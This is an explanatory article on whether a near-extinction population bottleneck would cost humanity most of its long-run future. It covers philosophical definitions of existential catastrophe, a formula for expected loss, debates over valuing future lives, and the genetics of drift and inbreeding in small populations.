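# Human extinction and population bottlenecks: what a near-extinction would mean for the long-run future

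## What is a population bottleneck, and what is the argument about it?

A population bottleneck is a sharp fall in the size of a population, after which every later member descends from the few who remained. The black robin of New Zealand, for example, fell to five birds in 1980, and every black robin alive today descends from a single female. Humanity could pass through a bottleneck if a nuclear war, an engineered disease, an asteroid or an accident with a powerful new technology killed nearly everyone. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole ask whether the survivors' descendants would last, whether they would recover science and industry, and what their civilisation would be like if they did. Some argue that a near-extinction could deprive humanity of most of its long-run future, even though some people would survive.

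There is no agreed number of survivors below which a disaster counts as a bottleneck, but a bottleneck would require a far higher death toll than most people have in mind when they imagine the end of the world. Slightly more than eight billion people are alive now. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would leave over eighty million, about the population of Germany. Humanity would fall to tens of thousands only if about one person in a hundred thousand survived.

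A population's census size is the number of people alive. Its effective population size (Ne) is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. Ne is usually well below the census size because children and old people do not breed, and some adults have many offspring while others have none. Estimates of ancient human numbers from DNA are estimates of Ne, whereas scenarios of future disaster use census sizes. Anyone who compares the two without converting them will underestimate how many people were alive in the ancient population.

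Writers on the future also use "bottleneck" loosely, for a dangerous period of history that humanity has to get through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a period in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he suggests that accelerating technology may be bringing humankind to a "critical phase in its career". He connects this idea with the Great Filter, the hypothesis that at least one extremely improbable step lies between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Such a step would explain why astronomers have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life, and if it is not in humanity's past, it may lie in the near future. Humanity might get through such a period without its population ever falling below billions, and an asteroid might cause a literal bottleneck even in an otherwise peaceful century. From here on, "bottleneck" has only its literal sense of few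 survivors.

### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) amends the obvious definition of extinction, the end of the human species, to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. She refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than the human species because people might evolve into a different species, or give way to other beings just as intelligent and just as capable of a good life, without anything having gone wrong. These amendments make no difference for survivors who dwindle to nothing over a few generations, since they leave no successors of any kind. Extinction then happens when the last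 person dies, although some forecasting studies count humanity as already extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remain.

"Global catastrophe" is a much looser term. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who apply "global catastrophic risk" to anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. That includes both a bad pandemic and human extinction.

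Most later work relies on a narrower term, "existential risk", from Bostrom's 2002 paper. He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counts a global disaster as endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it, so even a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable, though horrible. A bottleneck is certainly global, but whether it is endurable depends on what happens to the survivors' descendants, perhaps thousands of years later.

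An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One example short of extinction is an irrecoverable collapse, after which people survive but never regain their former numbers, science and industry. Bostrom classes this as a "crunch", in which human life goes on but its further development stops for good. (A stagnant world government could also cause a crunch, without any disaster.) He thinks a crunch is much less probable than sudden extinction, though this is his impression and not a calculation. Greaves also gives irrecoverable collapse as one of her main examples, in which a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. Another of her examples is a permanent world dictatorship, which need not involve a bottleneck because billions of people might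 live under it.

Greaves also makes Bostrom's "potential" more precise. She ends up close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, meaning the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures. She measures the value of the future by what would be lost if everyone died at once and painlessly. She deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague, remarking that 90 per cent would do and 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

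If the measure is expected value lost, a bottleneck is an existential catastrophe from the moment it happens, provided the survivors' prospects are bad enough. If only value actually lost counted, nobody living soon after a near-extinction could know whether it had been an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on whether their remote descendants recovered. Greaves makes the same point about a dictatorship that may or may not prove permanent.

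### The argument

The case for treating a bottleneck as nearly as serious as extinction runs as follows.

1. Some catastrophes would kill nearly everyone and leave very few people alive.
2. A population that small may die out later, even after the original danger has passed.
3. If it does not die out, it may never rebuild a technological civilisation.
4. If it does rebuild, its future may be narrower or worse than the one humanity would otherwise have had.
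5. So a bottleneck can cost much of what extinction costs.

Bostrom briefly discusses premises 2 and 3. He doubts that modern civilisation would be certain to arise again after a collapse, because we may have used up too many of the easily reached resources a primitive society would need. He also does not know whether people living in primitive conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals.

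The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, comes closer to a full statement and is especially useful on premise 1. He argues that the breakdown of society after a war or a plague would cause many of the deaths. This matters because it is hard to see how either could directly kill all but a tiny remnant. A modern economy depends on continuous supplies of electricity, water, food, transport and medicine, and a long failure in any one of these can bring down the rest. Cooperation fails too. People usually keep their bargains because they expect to need one another's trust later, and that reason weakens in a severe crisis. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one when his life is at stake. Others then expect to get away with theft, and still others stop making anything a thief could take.

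Hanson adds a statistical reason for taking the largest disasters seriously. For many kinds of disaster, the frequency of events above a given severity appears to follow a power law, meaning it is inversely proportional to the severity raised to a fixed power. When that power is below one, the few largest events account for most of the expected deaths. Hanson cites a published estimate of 0.41 for deaths in war. At that value, doubling the size threshold makes wars above it only about a quarter less frequent, so larger wars account for more deaths in total than smaller ones. He acknowledges that a curve fitted to ordinary wars may not hold for an event that kills most of humanity, since the records contain no such event.

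Even if it does hold, extremely large disasters need not cause a bottleneck. Hanson first considers a world in which individuals differ little in their ability to survive. Almost every disaster then either leaves a large part of the population alive or kills everyone, because only a narrow range of severities would leave a handful of survivors. What premise 1 describes would almost never happen. If people differ a lot, because some are isolated, well supplied or naturally resistant, then disasters over a wide range of severities would leave a few survivors. Hanson concludes that in this second world it may be worth making people differ even more, for instance by building refuges from which a few could start again. In the first world, prevention is the only hope. How much people differ in their ability to survive seems to be the main uncertainty about premise 1, and the answer varies by disaster,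 since surviving a famine would depend on quite different things from surviving a contagious disease.

Hanson uses a simple rule as a reference point for what happens next. If at least a hundred people remain reasonably close together, they live as hunter-gatherers, slowly return to farming, and regain our present numbers and productivity within twenty thousand years. If fewer remain, humanity dies out within a few generations. He takes the figure of a hundred from estimates that groups of about seventy people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. But people who set out to settle new land are not much like the dazed survivors of a global disaster. The rule also excludes premise 3, because every group above the threshold eventually recovers. Bostrom worried about depleted resources, but Hanson thinks they would probably matter little because growth rates do not seem to depend much on them.

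*Population After a Catastrophe*, a more recent defence of premise 4 by a researcher at the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, argues that a near-existential catastrophe would probably reduce the value of the future even if civilisation recovered. This is partly because civilisation would be less resilient, and partly because of the "lock-in" of bad values, which become so entrenched that later generations cannot get rid of them. The paper concludes that avoiding such catastrophes should rank alongside avoiding existential ones. But its worked example is a fall to one billion people, the world population in about 1800, which is far too large to be a bottleneck. If the reasoning is right, it applies to a much wider class of disasters than the numbered argument does, and it cannot by itself show that the harm comes from very small numbers.

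Premises 2, 3 and 4 are only about what *may* happen, so the conclusion is only about what *can* be lost through a bottleneck. Someone could accept every line of the argument and still think that survivors would almost certainly recover and lose very little. How much a bottleneck matters depends on how likely these possibilities are.

### A formula for the loss

It helps to write the possibilities down in a form that keeps them apart. The formula below is only bookkeeping, and it comes from none of the authors above:

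L = p_E + p_B[x + s + (1 − x − s)d]

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the expected share of the future's value that humanity loses through catastrophes of the kind in question, over some stated period.
- p_E is the probability of outright extinction, in which the catastrophe itself kills everyone.
- p_B is the probability of a bottleneck, in which the catastrophe leaves a few survivors.
- x is the probability, given a bottleneck, that humanity later dies out without having rebuilt.
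- s is the probability, given a bottleneck, that people live on but never rebuild.
- d is the share of the future's value that is lost even if they do rebuild.

Outright extinction loses the whole future, so p_E enters at full weight. A bottleneck has three possible outcomes. With probability x, the survivors' line ends and the whole future is lost. With probability s, people persist but never rebuild, which a first pass also counts as a total loss. This slightly overstates the loss, since even a permanent subsistence society would contain lives worth living, but their value is probably small compared with everything a technological civilisation might have achieved. With probability 1 − x − s, the survivors rebuild and the loss is only d. The sum in square brackets is the expected loss from a bottleneck, as a share of the loss from extinction.

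Subtracting the bracket from one gives the share of the future that survives a bottleneck on average. This equals (1 − x − s)(1 − d), which is the chance of rebuilding multiplied by the share of value kept after rebuilding. If either factor is close to zero, having survivors is hardly better in the long run than having none. If both are close to one, a bottleneck is an enormous tragedy for the people who live through it or die in it, but a small setback for the future as a whole. The less likely survivors are to rebuild, the less it matters what sort of civilisation they would build.

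Greaves's definition fits this scheme fairly well. A bottleneck is an existential catastrophe in her sense roughly when the bracketed expression exceeds whatever she would accept as a large fraction. The match is only approximate because she measures the loss against the future as people already expect it to be, including its existing risks, whereas the formula measures it against a future without such a catastrophe. The two baselines are nearly the same while L is small.

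A group that lives at subsistence for a very long time and then dies out could go under x or s, but the choice does not change L because both count as total losses. The loss from delay, such as Hanson's twenty thousand years, belongs in d, as does any added risk that a rebuilt civilisation later destroys itself because of the bottleneck's effects on it. In principle, d could be negative. *Population After a Catastrophe* allows that survivors might emerge with a stronger sense of responsibility for the future, and a civilisation founded on that might do better than ours.

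The three quantities depend on the circumstances of the bottleneck. A hundred people in one valley have better prospects than a hundred scattered over several continents, and a disaster that ruins the climate for decades leaves survivors worse off than one that is over in a week. Any single value for x, s or d is therefore an average over many different bottlenecks. The sections below cover the evidence on x (genetics, demography and the human past), then s (the record of past collapses and the requirements of industry), and then d (the ways in which a few survivors might shape a later civilisation).

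## Why would extinction be so much worse than a disaster with survivors?

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expects most people to think the opposite. Discussions of why extinction matters usually start from this passage, which Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

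If only deaths counted, most people would be right. In a world of eight billion, the 99 per cent war kills about 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone else adds only eighty million. Parfit disagrees because of how much time lies ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. If some people survived the war, their descendants might still live through the rest of that history, which extinction would prevent.

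Parfit thinks people with quite different values could agree that extinction would be much worse than a disaster with survivors. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the vast amount of happiness that would never exist. People who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world could say that the highest achievements in these areas lie in future centuries.

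The comparison depends on the assumption that the eighty million survivors or their descendants would recover. If they did not, the 99 per cent war would already have destroyed most of humanity's future, and killing the survivors would add little to the loss. Recovery is a fair assumption for a population the size of Germany's. But Parfit's example leaves out the range between eighty million survivors and none, which includes all bottlenecks. Somewhere in that range, the survivors' prospects must go from good to hopeless.

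In the formula from the previous section, let B be the bracketed sum, x + s + (1 − x − s)d, which is the average share of the future's value lost when a disaster leaves survivors. Going from peace to such a disaster loses B, and going from there to extinction loses the remaining 1 − B. Parfit's ranking therefore holds only if B is below one half, and "very much greater" requires B to be far below one half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a few thousand survivors had a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding and that a rebuilt civilisation would keep 80 per cent of the original value. Then 24 per cent of the future's value survives on average, so B is 0.76. Someone who agreed with Parfit about the importance of the future would have to reverse his ranking for that disaster, because it would cause most of the long-run loss that extinction would.

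### Putting a number on the future

Bostrom's 2013 paper uses Parfit's billion years to estimate how much future life extinction could prevent. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person exists yet. His low estimate assumes the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, which makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If people settled the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10^34 years of biological human life. If future minds ran on computers, he estimates 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

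Bostrom then multiplies these totals by small probabilities. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would save an expected hundred million lives out of 10^16. For the larger estimate, he supposes only a 1 per cent chance that 10^52 is correct and a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives, but his inputs give 10^30. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation in *help me understand this expected value calculation* could not make sense of it. The error understates his case and hardly matters at this scale.

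Bostrom concludes that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should generally try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, since preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end.

If a disaster leaves only a 1 per cent chance that humanity never recovers, the expected loss on the low estimate of 10^16 lives is 10^14 lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Even a small B would therefore matter more in this calculation than the deaths in the disaster itself. A slow recovery would matter little, and Bostrom regards even several million years as a brief delay on this scale.

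He is less sure that a permanent collapse is likely. One might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes an "unrecovered collapse" must explain why they never do. He mentions three possible causes: the permanent loss of some critical resource, irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, and a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and can't be erased.

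### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make a better world. He still thinks the calculations about existential risk are wrong, for three reasons.

Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point applies to the total risk over a billion years. People alive now have some influence over the risk in their own century but very little over the risk a million centuries from now. To have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk in every century down to about two in a million. Many of those who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

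The next mistake is to ignore the other dangers. Humanity would still face them after escaping one catastrophe, so the future that is saved may be short. If the risk of extinction in each century is a constant r, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding these chances up over a very long period gives an expected future of about (1 − r)/r centuries. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, that is four centuries, and Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, which assumes a population of a billion, falls to four billion. At 1 per cent a century there would be about 10^11 lives, and at 0.1 per cent about 10^12.

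Thorstad works through an example from biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its existing level. With ten billion people alive, each century contains 10^12 years of life. If b is the biological part of the risk per century, the spending adds

10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

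expected years of life when it lowers the risk in every century, and only

10^12 × 0.01b / r

when it lowers the risk in the present century alone. If b is 2 per cent, the original estimate came to about 12 cents for each year of life saved. A total risk of 20 per cent a century raises this to $50, and counting only the present century raises it to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is around $100. A high level of risk therefore makes it less valuable to remove any one danger, which is the opposite of what people usually assume.

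This affects Parfit's comparison too. If only four billion future lives are at stake, the 7.9 billion deaths in the 99 per cent war outnumber them, and most people's intuition looks right. If the population stays at ten billion, forty billion future lives are at stake and Parfit is right, though by a much smaller margin than he had in mind.

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. Once humanity has many self-sustaining settlements in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. An advanced civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and would be better at foreseeing trouble. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and argues, it seems rightly, that the case for astronomical value depends on it if risk today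 is high. But the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable, because long futures count heavily in an average over possible futures. A 1 per cent chance of a future with 10^16 lives still adds 10^14 to the expected total. Whether to stake large sums on such a chance is a separate dispute about how to treat small probabilities of enormous gains.

Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom asks how many people the Earth could hold, when he should ask how many there are likely to be. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries have long been below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever live, even without a catastrophe. He finds little support among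 demographers for the idea that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the trend. He leaves open what follows from the possibility that computer-based minds might multiply far more readily than people.

Optimism about settling space does not remove the problem. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a future in which humanity begins to spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light within a thousand years. In his model, spending a million dollars on humanity's survival does more good than spending it on global health as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad changes one assumption, so that each new settlement takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out its own settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent.

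If falling fertility leaves the population shrinking at a fixed rate, the number of future births is proportional to the number of people alive now. If a war then killed 99 per cent of people and the survivors went on having children at the old rate, 99 per cent of future births would be lost, and extinction would eliminate only the remaining 1 per cent. Thorstad reports a milder conclusion by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, that wars and famines may reduce the number of future lives by at least a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

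Survivors of a collapse might not keep having small families, since Thorstad himself connects low fertility with industrial society. In earlier societies, people had as many children as the food supply allowed, and populations recovered quickly after a loss. If the survivors' descendants returned to that pattern and their history resembled ours, in which about a hundred billion people have lived so far, a bottleneck could even increase the number of people who ever live. Many of those lives would be short and hard, and few people would call the increase a benefit, which suggests that counting future lives is a poor way to measure how bad a bottleneck would be.

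### When a bottleneck counts as an existential catastrophe

High risk in later centuries shortens the future with or without a bottleneck, so it affects the *share* of the future that a bottleneck destroys much less than the amount. Greaves uses shares to define an existential catastrophe, which is roughly the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. She reaches this definition by testing several rivals, and a bottleneck with uncertain recovery shows how they differ. Suppose a disaster leaves a few thousand people, who have a 5 per cent chance of rebuilding and would lose nothing if they did. The table applies each definition to this case.

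| An existential catastrophe is an event that ... | Does this bottleneck qualify? |
|---|---|
| ends intelligent, sentient life from Earth prematurely | No. If the survivors' line dies out later, that later event qualifies |
| destroys much of the value the future would actually have had | Yes if the survivors fail to rebuild, no if they succeed |
| destroys much of the future's expected value | Yes, because 95 per cent of it is gone |
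| makes the best future still possible much worse | No, because full recovery is still possible |
| greatly lowers the future's expected value, assuming humanity acts as well as it can | Perhaps not, if good enough decisions would secure recovery |
| greatly lowers the objective chance of a good future | Yes, if the real chance of recovery is as low as 5 per cent |

Two of these definitions are attempts to clarify humanity's "potential", the word that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use in their definitions. If potential means the best future that is still possible, then hardly anything could destroy it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. It seems absurd to deny that this is an existential catastrophe because of that small chance, and the same goes for a bottleneck with a 5 per cent chance of recovery. Even after extinction, humans could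 in principle reappear through an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation, so extinction itself would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. By that measure, survivors who could rebuild by cooperating perfectly would have lost very little potential, even if everyone expected them to fight. Greaves rejects this measure, since many of the worst scenarios are bad precisely because people will not act as well as they could.

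A definition based on actual losses has a different drawback. If helping a stranger across the road led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though she does not think it refutes the definition.

Expected value raises a further problem, because an event can lower it either by doing harm or by revealing harm already done. If the survivors of a bottleneck discovered, ten years on, that the disaster had made them all sterile, their expectations for the future would collapse that day, but the discovery itself would harm nobody's prospects. Greaves deals with a parallel case, in which people learn that a dictatorship is permanent, by distinguishing two ways of revising probabilities. "Conditioning" on an event means updating on the news that it has happened, which tends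 to make the discovery count as the catastrophe. "Counterfactual imaging" means asking how things would go if the event were to happen, without inferring anything about its causes, which makes the catastrophe the disaster that sterilised the survivors. Greaves prefers imaging. She thinks a definition in terms of objective chances could also give the right answer, but it is hard to say which level of description, from chemistry up to social science, should supply them.

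Her final version requires the loss to be permanent. This rules out an unrealistic case she has in mind, in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people and life then returns to normal. The requirement matters for bottlenecks because the deaths, however many, happen within a short period. A disaster that killed all but a thousand people would not qualify if those thousand were certain to recover everything.

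If the survivors in the table did rebuild against the odds, the bottleneck would still have been an existential catastrophe, but a later "existential eucatastrophe" would have made up for it. Greaves borrows this term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event that at least roughly doubles the future's expected value.

### Views on which future people do not count

All of this assumes that it is bad if people who could have existed never do. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway, and Parfit's argument then loses most of its force. Extinction kills eight billion people. A bottleneck with ten thousand survivors kills all but about one in 800,000 of them, so the two are almost equally bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "equivalence views", on which extinction is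 bad only in so far as the process of dying out is bad, from "further-loss views", on which the absence of later generations is an extra loss. (There are also pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity ended, for example because of what people do to other animals.)

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if no principle permitting it could be justified to each person affected. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two can count, because only they give an actual person grounds for complaint. By that standard, a slow bottleneck full of hunger and grief could easily be worse than a sudden,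 painless extinction.

The best-known difficulty for such views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit himself raised in Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large events change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people exist. Suppose a war reduces humanity to a few villages, and three centuries later their inhabitants lead hard lives that are still worth living. None of these villagers would have existed without the war, so none of them can say that it made them worse off, and a strict person-affecting view gives no grounds for complaint on their behalf. In the formula, such a view gives almost no weight to s or d, and counts x only for what the last generations suffer. Most people would find it hard to believe that a permanent collapse matters so little.

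The problem prompted Parfit to look for an impersonal ethics, but he did not find a satisfactory one. Standard utilitarian principles led him to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Defenders of person-affecting views can therefore say that both sides have unwelcome implications. Thorstad grants that if adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, Bostrom's argument may fail however large the numbers are.

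### Valuing humanity's continuation

People can also care about extinction without adding up future lives. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity does not go extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them. This leaves the question of why having survivors should matter so much.

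The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers how the prospect of extinction would affect people alive now. *Death and the Afterlife*, published in *Boston Review*, describes a doomsday scenario in which you know that you will live out a normal life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death, killing everyone then alive. He thinks this prospect would do more than the certainty of our own deaths to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering. A person might see little point in looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, if nobody would be around to benefit. So he argues that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. This reason to dread extinction does not depend on whether the future holds 10^16 lives or thirty billion. It applies less clearly to a bottleneck, in which the species would go on for a while at least, but nobody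 would be left to continue most of what people now work for.

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, finds the reason in humanity's "final value", meaning that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a great work of art may be. He contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The right response to something with final value is to preserve it rather than to make as many copies as possible. If that is all that matters, survivors make an enormous difference, because even a few thousand people living by hunting and gathering for the next million years would keep humanity going. In that case, s would count for far less than the formula assumes, and x would be what matters.

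It depends, though, on what has to survive. Frick leaves that question open. The essay *‘Humanity’* suggests that people seldom use the word to mean simply all living humans, and tend to mean something more like a corporate body distinct from its members. Robert Adams (1989) gives a fuller account in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, his critical notice of Parfit's book. He describes a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts, particular cultural traditions and the hope of a more just society. Continuity with the past matters to such a project, as it does to a person's own life. A bottleneck after which nobody read, did science or remembered the old traditions would end most of this project even if the species lasted indefinitely. So Adams's view gives nearly full weight to s and some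 weight to d, since a rebuilt civilisation that had lost all connection with ours would carry on a different project.

Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial, coming from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects any impartial reasons to eventually become reasons for ending it. On his view, if a bottleneck threatened to end humanity, the reasons to continue would belong mainly to the survivors and depend on what they still cared about.

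## What does a small population do to genetic diversity?

After a bottleneck, the survivors' descendants would lose genetic variants by chance and would increasingly have children with relatives. Both problems could raise x, the probability that humanity later dies out. They have brought animal populations of a few dozen close to extinction, but some species have recovered from ten or fewer founders.

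### Genetic drift

People carry two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random to each child. Luck alone can therefore make a variant of a gene (an allele) more or less common from one generation to the next. For example, if a man has the only copy of a variant and has two children, there is a one in four chance that neither inherits it and the variant is lost. Geneticists call this random change genetic drift. Its effects mostly cancel out in a large population but add up in a small one.

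Memorial University's *The effect of a Genetic Bottleneck on genetic variability* illustrates drift with a box of balls in five colours, where each ball represents one copy of a gene. Only one red ball and one blue ball get through the bottleneck. After the population recovers, the box is full again, with nine red balls and seven blue ones, but the black, yellow and green balls are permanently lost.

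The usual measure of diversity is heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population differ. An idealised population of size Ne has 2Ne copies of each gene. If someone draws two copies from the next generation, there is a 1/(2Ne) chance that both descend from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical unless one has mutated. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two copies drawn from the parents. Each generation therefore keeps a share 1 − 1/(2Ne) of the heterozygosity, and the share left after t generations is

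(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

A population with an Ne of 50 keeps 99 per cent of its heterozygosity after one generation and about 90 per cent after ten. One with an Ne of 10 keeps 95 per cent after one generation and 60 per cent after ten.

Ne can be much smaller than the number of adults who have children, especially if one sex is scarce. If Nm men and Nf women have children, then

Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf)

A group of 50 men and 50 women has an Ne of 100. A group of 10 men and 90 women has an Ne of only 36, because the 10 men supply half of the next generation's genes. With one man and 99 women, Ne is about four.

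A short bottleneck does little damage to heterozygosity. One generation at an Ne of 50 removes 1 per cent, whereas fifty generations at an Ne of 500 remove about 5 per cent. Masatoshi Nei, Takeo Maruyama and Ranajit Chakraborty showed in a 1975 mathematical model that the loss also depends heavily on how fast the population recovers. If a population restarts with an Ne of 10 that doubles every generation, it keeps about 90 per cent of its original heterozygosity, and most of the loss happens in the first three generations. If Ne grows by only 10 per cent a generation, the population keeps about 57 per cent. Because losses accumulate each generation, the length of the bottleneck that some geneticists propose for 930,000 years ago matters as much as its depth. New mutations restore diversity extremely slowly.

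### Rare variants go first

Heterozygosity is a poor guide to what happens to rare variants. Fifty random survivors carry a hundred copies of each gene. If a variant made up 1 per cent of all copies before the disaster, the chance that none of the fifty carries it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a variant at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Yet the same fifty people keep 99 per cent of the heterozygosity, because rare variants seldom account for a difference between two randomly drawn copies. Maruyama and Fuerst (1985), in *Population Bottlenecks and Nonequilibrium Models in Population Genetics. II*, modelled a large population that shrinks and then stays small, and also found that it loses alleles faster than heterozygosity, and rare alleles fastest. If only one man and one woman survived, they would carry at most four variants of any gene (Memorial University, *Effect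 of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity (Chakraborty et al. 1975)*).

Most rare variants do nothing useful, and many are harmful, so losing them often does no harm. But a few might have protected their carriers against a new disease. A population can adapt quickly only from variants it already has, since the right new mutation may take a very long time to appear. Diversity is especially valuable in the major histocompatibility complex, a group of genes that help the immune system recognise infections. If everyone has the same versions of these genes, a germ that evades one person's immune system can probably evade everyone's.

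This kind of damage might not show for centuries, until a new disease arrived. It is hard to say how much the damage would matter to humans, who adapt to new conditions largely through clothing, tools and medicine. Survivors who had lost most of their technology would depend more on their genes. Survivors also might not be a random sample, because an epidemic that killed nearly everyone would tend to spare people with some inherited resistance to it.

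### Inbreeding depression

Everyone carries some harmful recessive variants, which do little or no damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Relatives are likely to carry the same ones, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. Geneticists measure inbreeding with the coefficient F, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. F is 1/16 for the child of first cousins and 1/4 for the child of a brother and sister. In a small closed population, F rises even if everyone avoids having children with close relatives, because after enough generations everybody is related.

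Survival tends to fall exponentially as F rises:

S = S0 × e^(−bF)

Conservationists use the program *Vortex* to simulate small populations. It applies this formula to survival in the first year of life, according to *The relative importance of reproduction and survival*, a paper on two dolphin populations. S0 is the survival rate of young whose parents are unrelated, and the constant b is the number of "lethal equivalents" in a single set of genes. One lethal equivalent could be one variant that kills everyone with two copies, or ten variants that each kill a tenth of those with two copies.

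Inbreeding can severely reduce survival. *Inbreeding depression in red deer calves* reports that in a wild population, the average calf with an inbreeding coefficient (F) of 0.25 had less than a 15 per cent chance of surviving its first year, compared with 62 per cent for calves of unrelated parents. The estimated effect was 4.35 lethal equivalents, and it did not measurably depend on environmental conditions.

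Evidence on humans comes mostly from marriages between relatives. According to *Characterizing and Eliminating the Inbreeding Load*, Newton Morton and colleagues made the first estimate of lethal equivalents from records of Catholic couples in two French departments who had needed the Church's permission to marry. They compared the families of first cousins and of more distant cousins with those of unrelated couples. *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*, which covers eight royal families, found that inbreeding lowered the chance that children of the Spanish Habsburg dynasty would reach age ten. The effect was clearest when the analysis left out miscarriages, stillbirths and deaths soon after birth, and the mother's own inbreeding made no detectable difference.

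We can combine the two formulas because the average F in a closed population is one minus the share of heterozygosity it has kept. The table shows child survival after ten generations, relative to that of children of unrelated parents, for two illustrative values of b, each held constant throughout.

| Ne | Heterozygosity kept | Average F | Relative survival if b = 1 | Relative survival if b = 4 |
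|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.40 | 67% | 20% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.10 | 91% | 68% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 | 99% | 96% |

Suppose each woman in the surviving population has six children and, without inbreeding, three of them would live to have children of their own. The population would then grow by half every generation. With an Ne of 50 and b equal to 1, about 2.7 children survive and the population still grows quickly. With an Ne of 10 and the same b, only two survive, so growth stops. If b is 4, growth almost stops even with an Ne of 50, and with an Ne of 10 the population collapses. Slower growth also keeps Ne low for longer, which raises F further, a feedback that conservationists call an extinction vortex.

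### Purging

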